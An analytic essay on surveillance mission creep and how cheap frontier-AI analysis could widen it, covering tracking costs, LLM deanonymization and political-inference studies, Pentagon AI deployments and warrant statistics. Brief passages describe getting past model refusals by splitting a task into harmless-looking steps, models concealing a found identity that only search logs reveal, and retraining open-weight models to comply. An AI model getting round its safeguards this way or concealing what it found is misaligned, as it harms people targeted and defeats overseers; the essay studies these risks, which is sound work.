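The hardest part would be finding out how agencies used each power. Section 213, which covers delayed-notice warrants, has yearly figures because Senator Russell Feingold distrusted it and persuaded Congress to require them. Legislators are more likely to demand figures for powers that worry them, so the powers with good records are not typical. Even those records can be flawed. The courts, for example, counted secret visits to homes together with email searches.

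GAO's survey of fusion centres comes closest to a fair sample. GAO spoke to officials in all 50 states and the District of Columbia, so its finding that missions had widened does not merely reflect a choice of notorious centres. It contacted only eight local centres and warned that the results might not hold for local centres generally. The survey is good evidence that most state centres expanded beyond counterterrorism, but it provides little evidence about wiretaps or cameras. The centres also shared the same funding problems and federal partners, so they are not 50 independent tests.

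These cases are not a fair sample, but they show that the widening of authorised uses is more than a rare accident in one country or one kind of agency. It happened with a Singaporean health database, British councils and American police. It can also be reversed, since parliaments in both Singapore and Britain narrowed what they had allowed.

The cases also suggest that agencies use a power as far as its text permits, whatever its sponsors said when introducing it. Section 213 covered every federal crime, Singapore's code covered any data, and RIPA let councils watch people over minor offences. In each case officials did what the wording allowed. These three cases are famous for going wrong, so they can only suggest a pattern. To test it, researchers would need to look for broadly worded powers that were justified to the public on narrow grounds and that agencies used narrowly. If there are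 many, something other than the text must be restraining agencies.

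## Why cheaper analysis may widen use

An agency may leave a broadly worded power partly unused because it lacks staff. Following cars, reading messages and keeping files all take people, so an agency with few of them has to choose its targets. The case for expecting frontier AI to increase mission creep rests on four claims: scarce staff limited surveillance as much as law did, AI removes much of that limit, existing rules were written for human analysts and do not impose a new one, and agencies already have further uses in mind. Each claim has some evidence and faces a serious objection.

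### Scarce staff as a limit

In 2012 the US Supreme Court decided *United States v. Jones*, in which police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and monitored it for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents, and only an unusually important investigation could have justified that.

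Alito gave no figures, so Bankston and Soltani worked them out in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014). They put the cost of an FBI agent at $50 an hour, including benefits, and added expenses such as fuel and service fees but not the price of equipment.

| Method of tracking | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars following covertly | $275 | $184,800 |
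| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the cheapest carrier | $0.04 | $30 |

The beeper saved some money, but two agents still had to sit in the car. With GPS, agents only had to attach the device and remove it, so tracking someone with five cars cost about 770 times as much as using GPS. Bankston and Soltani draw on the legal scholar Harry Surden's argument that such costs work like an unwritten right. People were protected from month-long tracking because police could rarely afford it.

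The need for human staff is a weak protection against a government that is willing to recruit enough people. In East Germany, 1% of the population served as informants, in addition to the full-time staff of the Stasi, the secret police. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, cites this figure in a personal essay of March 2026, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. The shortage of staff didn't prevent mass surveillance, but it forced the state to recruit many citizens to carry it out.

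Nobody has measured whether staffing limited surveillance as much as law did. Among British councils, for example, the effects of a tighter law and smaller budgets are hard to separate. But the argument about AI depends only on the weaker claim that staff costs prevented a good deal of surveillance that the law allowed, and the tracking figures make that hard to doubt.

### The cost of reading a billion messages

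Bankston and Soltani counted the cost of obtaining a suspect's location but not the cost of reviewing the data afterwards. GPS and phone records had already made collection cheap by 2014, but people still had to interpret the results. Language models can now do much of that work.

Suppose an agency holds 1,000 messages from each of a million people and wants to find the messages that discuss a planned protest. Reading all one billion at 10 seconds each would take people about 2.8 million hours, which is a year's work for more than 1,000 FBI agents, and would cost $139 million at $50 an hour.

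Companies charge for language models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. At 50 tokens a message, the agency's messages come to 50 billion tokens. In September 2026, OpenAI released a small model, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 per million input tokens, as Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*. At that price, reading all the messages would cost $5,000, about one 28,000th of the cost of human readers. The price is falling quickly. Less than two months earlier, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* had set the price of the previous Luna model at $0.20, which would have made the bill $10,000.

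The actual cost would be higher, because companies also charge for what a model writes. A five-token label on every message would add $2,500 at Luna's price of $0.50 per million tokens of output. Repeating 200 tokens of instructions with each message would add $20,000, although the agency could avoid most of that by sending messages in batches. GPT-6 Sol, a more capable model, costs $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output. Using it to read and label the messages would cost $150,000, still about a thousandth of the cost of having people do the work.

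The sum omits some larger expenses. The agency has to obtain the messages, store them securely, connect them to a model on a classified network, where public prices may not apply, and check the results. If the model flags 1% of the messages and an analyst spends a minute on each flagged message, checking takes about 167,000 hours and costs $8.3 million. Analysts' time therefore remains by far the largest expense of a careful search, and an agency under pressure to save money can cut it by acting on the flags without checking them.

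Human readers are also partly the wrong comparison, because no agency would have hired 1,000 people for this task. It would have run a keyword search, which costs almost nothing. In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (Just Security, July 2026), Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center describes how the older tools worked. Analysts sorted information into categories such as names and phone numbers, and software then linked records with matching entries. ICE, for example, used a tool from the data company Palantir to connect people across government and commercial databases.

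A keyword search for "protest" would miss an organiser who never writes the word. A language model can find that person from the meaning of the messages, and can work on reports, transcripts and posts that nobody has sorted. An agency can now search by meaning for little more than it used to pay to search by word. How much that widens surveillance depends on how well models interpret text, and researchers have tested them on identifying anonymous writers and on guessing writers' traits.

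### Identifying people from what they write

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, collected the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each person's posts, and the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers. They then gave each summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%). It named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no name in nearly all the others.

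Each search cost between $1 and $4 and replaced work that could take a human investigator hours. Identifying a million people this way would cost $1 million to $4 million, far more than labelling their messages. But having investigators spend one hour on each person would cost $50 million.

A government would often be looking for one person among millions. To test how the number of candidates affects such a search, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's Hacker News accounts. Software compared summaries of the accounts and picked the 100 closest to each profile. One model then chose the most likely match, and a stronger model checked it. When set so that 90% of its matches were correct, the system found 68% of the accounts in a pool of 1,000 and 55% in a pool of 89,000. An older method found 0.1%. By extending the trend, the researchers estimate that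 the system would find about 45% in a pool of a million and 27% in a pool of 100 million.

These rates probably overstate the danger to people trying to stay hidden. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page may have revealed more in old posts than a cautious person would. Every person in the LinkedIn test also had an account in the pool, which an investigator could not assume.

Tests on interviews that the AI company Anthropic published with identifying details removed give a more realistic picture. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li used widely available models with web search to link 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. Lermen's team identified the scientists in 9 of 33. But both had picked interviews in which scientists described their own research, which made them easy to look up. In *AgentDoxx* (2026), Wen and Li tried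 all 1,250 interviews, which covered many other occupations, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%.

Researchers can't confirm such matches, because Anthropic did not publish the interviewees' identities. Wen and Li therefore had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum. They tested 15 configurations of AI models, and the best five each identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three models identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, from what they had learned in training.

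The hardest step was getting the right name into the search results. Even the best configuration did this for only 53% of the interviews, but once the name appeared, the models identified it 91% of the time. An intelligence agency can search phone records and its own files as well as the web, so it would probably find more people, though no public experiment has tested this.

AI has made a smaller difference where the data were already well organized. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used film ratings that Netflix had released without names. In the test with the least information about each person, AI agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method. Governments could already identify people from well-organized tables of data, but they could not cheaply identify them from ordinary writing.

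### Guessing traits

An agency that wants to find a certain kind of person, such as everyone likely to join a protest, has to infer people's traits as well as their identities. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell Republicans from Democrats. The test covered 3,511 people who had stated their party on Debate.org and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were popular in a conservative or a Democratic community.

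The researchers measured accuracy with an F1 score, which counts both missed cases and false alarms. On this task, guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect result 1. Using only nonpolitical posts, GPT-4o scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit. It did best by combining the posts it was most confident about, because a single post usually revealed little. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do better.

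Other researchers have inferred traits from the advertisements that people see online. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), the best model was right about a person's education 51% of the time and employment 53% of the time, compared with about 34% and 38% for human judges.

*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) found much less ability when it tested whether models from several companies could infer people's demographics from their posts. Anthropic's model, Claude, identified race correctly 79% of the time, no better than always guessing "White". On ideology, accuracy was 35%, compared with 31% for always choosing the most common answer. The test found improvement over this kind of guessing only for ideology and gender.

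Lee's team had set an easier task, because their models chose between two parties and the Reddit users were active partisans whom their own side had repeatedly applauded. Together, the experiments suggest that models can pick out committed partisans who write a lot, but they do not show that models can reliably tell most people's politics from everyday posts.

### Errors and slow integration

Even an accurate model makes many mistakes when it is used to find something rare. Suppose 100 of the million people are planning violence, and a model correctly classifies 99% of them and 99% of everyone else. It will flag 99 of the plotters and about 10,000 people who are not planning violence. None of the experiments on traits came near that accuracy.

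Errors, such as false leads that waste an agency's time, limit how widely it uses a model only if the agency finds out about them and suffers for them. Patel gives several reasons to doubt that this will happen. If a person flagged by a model never attacks anyone, the agency can't tell whether the model was wrong or something changed the person's plans. Analysts may trust a confident answer too readily, and may expect more blame for ignoring a correct flag than for acting on a mistaken one. Most of the harm from a mistaken flag falls on the person flagged, who may end up on a watchlist or face extra questioning at the border.

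An agency can also reduce errors by ignoring answers that the model marks as doubtful. For six configurations in Wen and Li's tests, keeping only the high-confidence answers raised the share that were correct from 18–45% to 89–97%. Those tests involved identifying people, where answers can be checked against a known identity, but a prediction that someone is dangerous can't be checked in the same way.

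Rules about the quality of intelligence may also slow agencies down. American intelligence directives require a finished report to show where each claim came from, so that readers can check it. Patel doubts that language models can meet this standard, because their statements can't be reliably traced to particular sources. Software that makes a model cite documents may help, though Patel notes that nobody has shown how well it works in this setting. Such rules affect finished reports more than the early search for leads, when analysts decide whom to look at.

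Connecting databases can take years even when governments want the result and the law allows it. Bøge and Lauritsen describe a plan to link the DNA databases of Europe's police forces. Seven countries agreed to it in 2005, and the EU made it law in 2008 with a deadline of August 2011. Some countries had no database, and some governments struggled to win the votes they needed to change national law. The databases also recorded different sets of genetic markers, which risked false matches, and much of the software could not exchange data. Five years after the deadline, the network still only partly worked.

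A language model would have removed few of those obstacles. It can read records in many formats, but it can't create a missing database or persuade a parliament. Bøge and Lauritsen see the case as showing how hard it can be to make laws, equipment and institutions work together. Cheaper analysis makes only part of that work easier, so it should have its quickest effect inside agencies that already hold large stores of text and control their own systems.

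### Rules written for human analysts

In the second article, the Just Security analysis of warrantless foreign surveillance, Patel argues that three protections for Americans depend on how people work. These protections cover data collected under both Section 702 and Executive Order 12333.

The five-year limit on keeping unreviewed information about Americans worked partly because analysts had no time to review everything. A model could review all of it and draft a reason for keeping each item, and the senior official who must approve exceptions could approve them in large numbers. Analysts might also mark more material as potentially useful because a model could later find a connection in it. Much less data would then be deleted under the limit, even if the rule itself stayed the same.

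A model that analyzes several intelligence reports together may be able to identify an American whose name is masked in them, without the recorded request that a reader would normally have to make to learn the name.

The experiments support Patel on masking. Wen and Li used standard software to hide names, places and organisations in 143 of their artificial interviews, in all of which some model had already identified the person. After masking, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Because of how these interviews were selected, the figure shows how little the masking helped but doesn't measure how many people are identifiable in general. Ko's team also found that agents sometimes identified people without being asked, so an analyst could learn a masked name without trying.

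The rules on U.S.-person queries apply when an analyst enters a term that identifies an American. An analyst could instead ask a model who is organising a protest, and the model might produce an American's messages even though nobody had entered that person's name, phone number or email address. The model could also write and refine its own search terms. Patel thinks a model can get round the limits on searching for one American's information by going through everyone's information.

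This analysis relies on the published rules, and agencies may have unpublished ones. Any opinion the FISA Court has written about AI remains classified. Officials could decide that a question to a model counts as a query, since a typed question arguably fits the FBI's definition. They would still have to decide whether a question that names no American is a U.S.-person query.

A stronger objection is that agencies can log a model's work more fully than an analyst's. An analyst who recognises a masked person while reading a report leaves no record of it, but a computer system can store every instruction, search and document. When Wen and Li instructed the models not to identify anyone, the average rate of correct identification on the 143 interviews fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, an auditor could tell from the search records, though not from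 the answers, that the model had already found it.

Policy determines whether agencies keep such records and let outsiders read them. Auditors would also face a staffing problem, since checking a billion machine decisions is as tedious as checking a billion messages. Barak points out that AI can scale up oversight as well as surveillance, but auditors would need access to the records and the money to use them.

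Courts could also replace a practical limit with a legal one. In *Jones*, five justices wrote that tracking a car for four weeks violated a reasonable expectation of privacy, but they gave no general test. For location tracking, Bankston and Soltani propose that a new technique violates reasonable expectations of privacy, and that the Fourth Amendment should limit it, if it costs a tenth as much as the previous technique or less. They admit that the tenfold line is somewhat arbitrary. The test would also be awkward to extend to language models, because it compares each technique with the previous one. A model is much cheaper than human readers but no cheaper than keyword search, so a court that compared it with keyword search would find no drop in cost.

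### Uses that agencies may have waiting

Cheaper analysis matters more if officials already want to do work they could not afford. During the Vietnam War, for example, a US Army programme called CONUS Intel monitored and infiltrated civil rights groups, anti-war demonstrators and women's liberation groups. According to Patel, it used some 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Since the Army committed that many agents to watching domestic politics, it is reasonable to think that some later officials would do the same work if it took far fewer.

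Patel sees similar demand today. Patel reads a 2025 presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism as broad enough to let the government investigate groups that oppose its policies. Agencies also hold large amounts of relevant data, some of it bought from commercial brokers. An analyst could ask a language model who in the data is likely to join a protest against ICE or organise an anti-abortion rally. These questions are Patel's hypothetical examples, not known requests.

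Unmet demand is hard to observe, because agencies don't publish lists of what they would do with more staff. But use may widen even without it. American fusion centres took on other work when they had few terrorists to look for, and an agency that gains spare analytical capacity might likewise look for ways to use it.

Which agencies misuse a system depends on more than its capability. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems used for surveillance or security, including Flock's licence-plate readers in the United States, live facial recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. They found the same features enabling authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ sharply between kinds of government. The features included the use of administrative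 data for law enforcement or political punishment, gaps in regulation, and users who did not follow the rules for human oversight.

Sania and colleagues place responsibility on the choices of developers, administrators and users. They studied systems for surveillance and similar purposes and did not compare them with systems that caused no concern, so their evidence can't show how much the technology itself contributed. Still, if they are right, two agencies with the same model and budget could use it very differently. The cost argument would then predict a general pressure towards wider use, but would give little help in predicting what any particular agency will do.

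### Officials who might refuse

Replacing staff with AI could also weaken a check on surveillance, even if it saved no money. Large-scale surveillance has needed many people, any of whom could refuse an order or tell the press. Barak warns that a government could have an army of AI agents that never leak or disobey an illegal order. The search of a billion messages would have needed more than 1,000 human readers, but a handful of people could run it with a model.

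People have not reliably refused to take part in improper surveillance. CONUS Intel found 1,500 agents for its work, and FBI staff ran improper searches of Section 702 data for years. But a single person can expose a programme, as Edward Snowden, a contractor, did when he leaked documents showing that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. When fewer people know about a programme, there is less chance that one of them will expose it.

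Developers can train models to refuse, and the experiments show that this partly works. When Lermen's team asked an agent to identify the 33 scientists, it refused or gave no answer in 22 cases. When Wen and Li instructed models not to identify anyone, GPT-5.6 Terra on its highest reasoning setting named nobody in 143 interviews, while Llama 4 Maverick named someone in 139. In 58% of the cases where models withheld the name, they still described distinguishing details, such as the person's job and institution.

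Refusals are also easy to avoid when a model is given only part of a task. Li got past existing safeguards by breaking the identification of a person into steps that each looked harmless. In Barak's example of a tax agency that runs on AI, leaders could order audits of their political opponents, and each audit would look routine to the model. A human tax inspector who reads the news may notice what the targets have in common.

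A model's refusals also depend on who controls it. Two of the five best configurations in Wen and Li's tests used models that anyone can download, including their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. An agency that runs such a model on its own computers can retrain it to comply, and the company that built it cannot stop this or even find out.

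## How governments have used frontier AI so far

American soldiers, officials and contractors now use frontier models for everyday work, and commanders have used AI in a war. It is harder to tell whether any agency has used such a model for purposes beyond the one it first announced, because most of the important uses are secret and many public accounts come from unnamed sources.

An expansion in a government's use of AI counts as confirmed when officials or official documents establish both the original purpose and the new use, and as reported when the account depends on unnamed sources. Some changes are open policy changes, which the government announced itself. In other cases, there is too little public evidence to classify the change. A confirmed expansion is not necessarily mission creep, because someone with the authority to approve the new use may have done so.

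### Rules for AI in national security

In October 2024 the Biden administration set rules for AI in national security systems, the computer systems that agencies use for intelligence, military command and similar work. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) barred agencies from using AI to track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer someone's politics solely from biometric data such as a face. It also barred them from letting AI make the final decision on a refugee's status.

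The word "solely" weakened the first of these bans, since an agency with another reason to track a protester could argue that the ban did not apply. The ban on inferring politics covered only inferences from biometric data, so an agency could still have asked a language model to guess people's politics from their posts, the task Lee's team tested.

The framework also required precautions for "high-impact" uses, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. An agency had to write down the system's intended purpose and risks, test it in realistic conditions, and have people periodically review whether its context had changed. These steps are well suited to limiting mission creep because they let an agency regularly compare how a system is used with its written purpose.

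Agencies, however, were responsible for enforcing the precautions themselves. An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of them for a year at a time. Agencies were to send their yearly inventory of high-impact uses to the president's national security adviser. The public was to learn how many waivers agencies had granted, but not necessarily what the waivers were for. Agencies had 180 days to comply, so the precautions became due in April 2025, three months after President Donald Trump took office. How far agencies followed them is not publicly known.

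Trump rescinded the memorandum behind the framework, along with its "associated guidance", in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" on AI adoption. It bars national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities".

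The new ban on surveillance adds little protection against mission creep because it prohibits only what agencies already lacked permission to do. If government lawyers decide that an existing authority covers a new use, the ban no longer applies to that use. The 2024 ban on tracking people solely for their speech prohibited a specific purpose, so lawyers would have found it harder to argue that the ban didn't apply.

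In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, the privacy campaign group EPIC objects that the new memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect people's rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, published in *Arms Control Today*, reads the memorandum together with an executive order on AI security as a sign of greater caution. Both can be right, since the memorandum requires testing and reliable systems. On surveillance, EPIC has the stronger argument, at least on the published text. The memorandum also requires a detailed governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, but the administration does not appear to have published the policy.

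Civilian agencies follow different rules. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It tells agencies to adopt AI while keeping safeguards for civil rights and privacy. But the memorandum exempts AI that is part of a national security system, as Mondaq's *OMB directs agencies to accelerate AI adoption and devise governance strategy* points out. It therefore did not replace the 2024 framework that Trump withdrew.

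### The Pentagon's AI platform and classified networks

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, a month after a similar award to OpenAI. The announcement mentioned combat and intelligence as well as office work, so the stated purpose was already partly military before these companies' models were later used in military operations.

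The first mass deployment came on 9 December 2025, when the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, launched the GenAI.mil platform (War Department, 2025). It began with Google's Gemini and was limited to unclassified data, which could include sensitive material. In a memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave writing documents and conducting research as examples of its use, according to *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025). In its much broader launch announcement, the department promised a future in which "every warfighter wields frontier AI".

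GenAI.mil grew quickly. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reported over 1.3 million users after five months, and by July 2026 there were almost 1.7 million (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). More than 3 million people are eligible to use the platform. The department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

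Adding users and suppliers does not by itself change a system's purpose. The department's staff have also created hundreds of thousands of AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own. Some of this work is mundane. A person familiar with OpenAI's part of the project told Vincent that staff could use ChatGPT for repetitive tasks such as filling out travel forms. But the department has published only the number of agents, not a list of what they do.

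In May 2026 the department announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, would supply AI for its classified networks, both those for secret data and those for more sensitive material. The announcement described the purposes as "warfighting, intelligence, and enterprise operations", which covers almost everything the department does. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the department would use the tools.

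The agreements allow "lawful operational use". Such terms, often called "all lawful uses" clauses, let a government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's own policy is stricter. In a July letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the department had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond this phrase. She asked whether the department used AI to analyse bulk data on Americans, including data it had bought, or to choose Americans for surveillance. The letter offers no evidence that the department has done either.

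Publishing the contracts would help, but it would not settle whether use has widened, because a clause that permits every lawful use also covers any lawful expansion. An outsider would have to compare the department's use of AI with the law on each kind of data, and Warren's question about purchased data suggests that the law may leave a great deal open.

### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model approved for the Pentagon's classified work. The military accessed it through Palantir, which also supplies ICE.

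On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cited two unnamed sources who said the military had used Claude during the operation. The Wall Street Journal also reported this, according to Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*. Anthropic would not discuss any particular mission, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

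The nearest thing to official confirmation that Claude was used in the raid came in March from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) quotes a podcast in which Michael described learning that Anthropic had asked Palantir whether its AI was used in the raid. Michael feared that a model might refuse to work in "the next fight like this one". His remark strongly implies that Claude had some part in the raid, but he is not quoted as saying so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied raising any concerns with Palantir about the raid, according to *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (Axios, 2026).

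None of these accounts explains what Claude did. It could have summarised documents or helped to plan the attack. Anthropic's public policy prohibited using its products to facilitate violence, so helping to plan the attack might have broken the company's terms while staying within the military's authority. An unnamed source told Fox News Digital, in a story carried by the radio station WFMD, that Anthropic could see how its model was used and was confident that all of that use complied. An outsider can't check that assurance without knowing what the task was.

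The evidence from the Iran war is better. After American strikes began on 28 February, US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said publicly that it was using a range of AI tools to help manage large amounts of data, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in a video that the tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that humans would always decide what to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) notes that Cooper did not name any system.

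What is known about Claude's part in the war comes from press reports. The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* reports that three people familiar with the military's Maven Smart System told the Washington Post that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, was helping to find and rank targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude's role was smaller than such reports suggest. It says Claude helps Maven's parts work together and makes the system easier to operate, but does not itself recommend targets. Some of Maven's main functions predate large language models.

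Maven is a clearer example of widening than Claude is. The Pentagon set up Project Maven by memo in 2017, initially to analyse drone video. Palantir took over the work after Google withdrew in 2018. The system now generates targets, matches them with weapons and assesses the damage after a strike. Proposing what to bomb is a different kind of activity from finding a vehicle in a video, so the change is transformative in Koops's sense.

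Maven's growth is weak evidence of mission creep. The 2017 memo described video analysis as a first task, which implies officials planned more. Choosing targets is also part of a military's job. In 2024, Palantir publicly announced a contract worth up to nearly $100 million to improve the system. Much of the growth came before Claude was involved, so it reveals little about whether frontier AI drives expansion.

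Limits on what AI may be used for would not have prevented the campaign's worst known failure, a missile strike that killed 175 people at a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and Defense Intelligence Agency data apparently still listed it as part of the base. Defense One argues that targeting had become faster than people could check. If so, the harm came from an authorised use that staff did not verify enough.

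### Immigration, visas and federal staff

Civilian agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. These are the best official record of domestic uses, but they give the least detail about some of the most flexible tools. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use common commercial products instead of describing every use, unless a use is high-impact. A general-purpose chat assistant could fall under this rule, and its new uses would then not be listed individually. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to provide even this certification.

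The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory of AI uses includes a Palantir service that uses language models to summarise and translate tips the public sends to ICE. ICE already collected tips to find people and crimes to investigate, so the service supports an existing purpose. It could still widen enforcement if ICE acts on tips that its staff previously had no time to read. The inventory would not show this, because it doesn't record how many more people officers investigate as a result of each use.

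The State Department's reported screening of visa holders is a stronger candidate for mission creep. Privacy International cites a March 2025 report on "Catch and Revoke", an effort to use AI to review foreign students' social media accounts and revoke the visas of those who seemed to support Hamas. The department had required most visa applicants to list their social media accounts since 2019, but checking applicants before admission is different from watching the political speech of people who already live in the country.

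Officials defended the visa revocations in public, but the account of AI's role comes from unnamed officials, and the report did not establish that the government used a frontier model. A keyword search could also have found many of the posts, though with more mistakes about who supported Hamas.

The evidence is weaker still for a report about the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In April 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump appointees had told some EPA managers that a team led by Elon Musk was using AI to monitor staff for messages hostile to Trump or Musk. Employers often monitor work accounts for security, but searching for political disloyalty would seriously widen that practice. However, the managers' information was secondhand, the agency disputed the report, and no document or official has confirmed that the monitoring took place.

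### British intelligence agencies

In November 2026 Privacy International reported on its attempt to find out how intelligence agencies use AI, focusing on Britain. It concluded that agencies can probably use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict people's movements, and identify targets. It also found that Britain exempts its intelligence agencies from many of its AI rules.

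Privacy International relied on leaked documents, procurement notices and official statements, and acknowledges that it had to infer some of what they left unstated. Its strongest evidence is about spending and equipment. In July 2025, for example, the UK government gave its fund for national security technology another £330 million over four years. Such spending shows that agencies want the capability, but not whose data they analyse or why.

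The investigation therefore cannot establish whether British agencies have widened their use of AI. To judge that, an outsider would need to know which uses ministers or senior officials first approved. Privacy International suspects that most of the world's intelligence agencies also use AI with few restrictions. This is plausible, but it goes well beyond the evidence, which comes mainly from one country.

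### How secrecy limits the evidence

| Case | What officials have confirmed | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Rescission of the 2024 framework | The full change, in a published memorandum | Open policy change |
| GenAI.mil | Its models and the number of users and agents | Open policy change, with agents' tasks unknown |
| AI on classified networks | The suppliers and broad purposes | Open policy change, with uses unknown |
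| Maven's growth into targeting | The original task and the later expansion | Confirmed widening, much of it before frontier AI |
| Claude in the Maduro raid | Nothing directly | Unknown |
| Claude in the Iran war | The use of AI, but not of Claude | Unknown |
| ICE's processing of tips | The use of language models | No widening shown |
| Screening of visa holders' posts | The revocations, but not the role of AI | Reported widening |
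| Monitoring of EPA staff | Nothing, and the agency disputes the report | Reported widening |
| British intelligence agencies | General statements about using AI | Unknown |

There is no publicly confirmed case of an agency using a frontier model beyond its authority, but outsiders have not been in a position to find one. The public learned about the FBI's improper Section 702 searches because the bureau had to log them, lawyers reviewed the logs, and the government released court opinions describing the violations. Nothing comparable is public for the military's use of AI on classified networks. If an analyst there had asked a model to rank protesters by influence, the public probably wouldn't know.

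Secrecy can also make governments' use of AI look wider than it is. The reports on Claude and the Maduro raid appeared during a contract dispute, when people on both sides had reasons to exaggerate Claude's importance. Officials exaggerate too. A wartime commander has an interest in describing AI as fast and effective, and intelligence chiefs may want rivals to overestimate their tools. Agencies that consider a new use and reject it normally leave no public sign of the decision.

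A use that looks unauthorised from outside may also have classified approval. Such an approval would show that the analyst had not acted alone, but it would not rule out mission creep through secret reinterpretation. The inventories that the 2024 framework required could help settle some of these cases, because each entry had to describe a high-impact use and its purpose. Any inventories that agencies compiled before June 2026 went to the White House, and none is public.

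## Warrants and the ways around them

Little is public about how agencies use frontier AI, so the best guide to which safeguards might limit it is how those safeguards worked on older powers. A warrant is the earliest safeguard to apply, because an agency must justify a search to a judge before carrying it out.

To get a warrant, an agency must convince a judge who has no part in the investigation that its evidence, usually given under oath, meets a set standard. In criminal cases the standard is probable cause, which according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) means a "fair probability" that the search will find evidence of a crime. The warrant must also describe what officers may search, so that they cannot look wherever they like. The application creates a record before anyone knows what the search will find, which makes it harder for officers to invent a reason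 afterwards.

Having to justify each target separately has probably limited surveillance more than the other three. In 2025 American agencies had almost 600 times as many targets under Section 702 as under the parts of FISA that require individual court orders. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because intelligence agencies are interested in far more people abroad than at home. But agencies would watch fewer people if they had to write an application for every Section 702 target.

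### How often judges refuse

US judges almost never refuse an application for an ordinary criminal wiretap. They authorised 3,554 and denied one in 2014, according to infoDOCKET's *Surveillance Data 2014 Wiretap Report Released by US Courts* (2015), and approved all 4,148 requests in 2015 (The Washington Times, 2016). The number authorised had fallen to 1,735 by 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*.

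If judges hardly ever refused, refusals can't explain that 58% fall. Cost and encryption may have contributed. The average wiretap in 2025 cost $92,963, and investigators could not read the messages in 486 of the 525 wiretaps where they encountered encryption. Under federal law, investigators must also normally show that other methods have failed or are unlikely to work, which most searches don't require. Some agents probably decide not to apply for a wiretap, and a count of refusals does not include those decisions.

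The FISA Court's approval rate depends on which applications are counted. The government must send the court a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. If the court raises concerns, the government can revise or drop the application. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) counts only final applications. It filed 254 in 2025. The court approved all 250 that asked for electronic surveillance and modified eight of the orders.

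The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts also counts changes the court required to drafts, and drafts the government abandoned after the court warned it would refuse them. By this count, the court changed or refused 39% of applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches in 2025, up from 26% in 2024.

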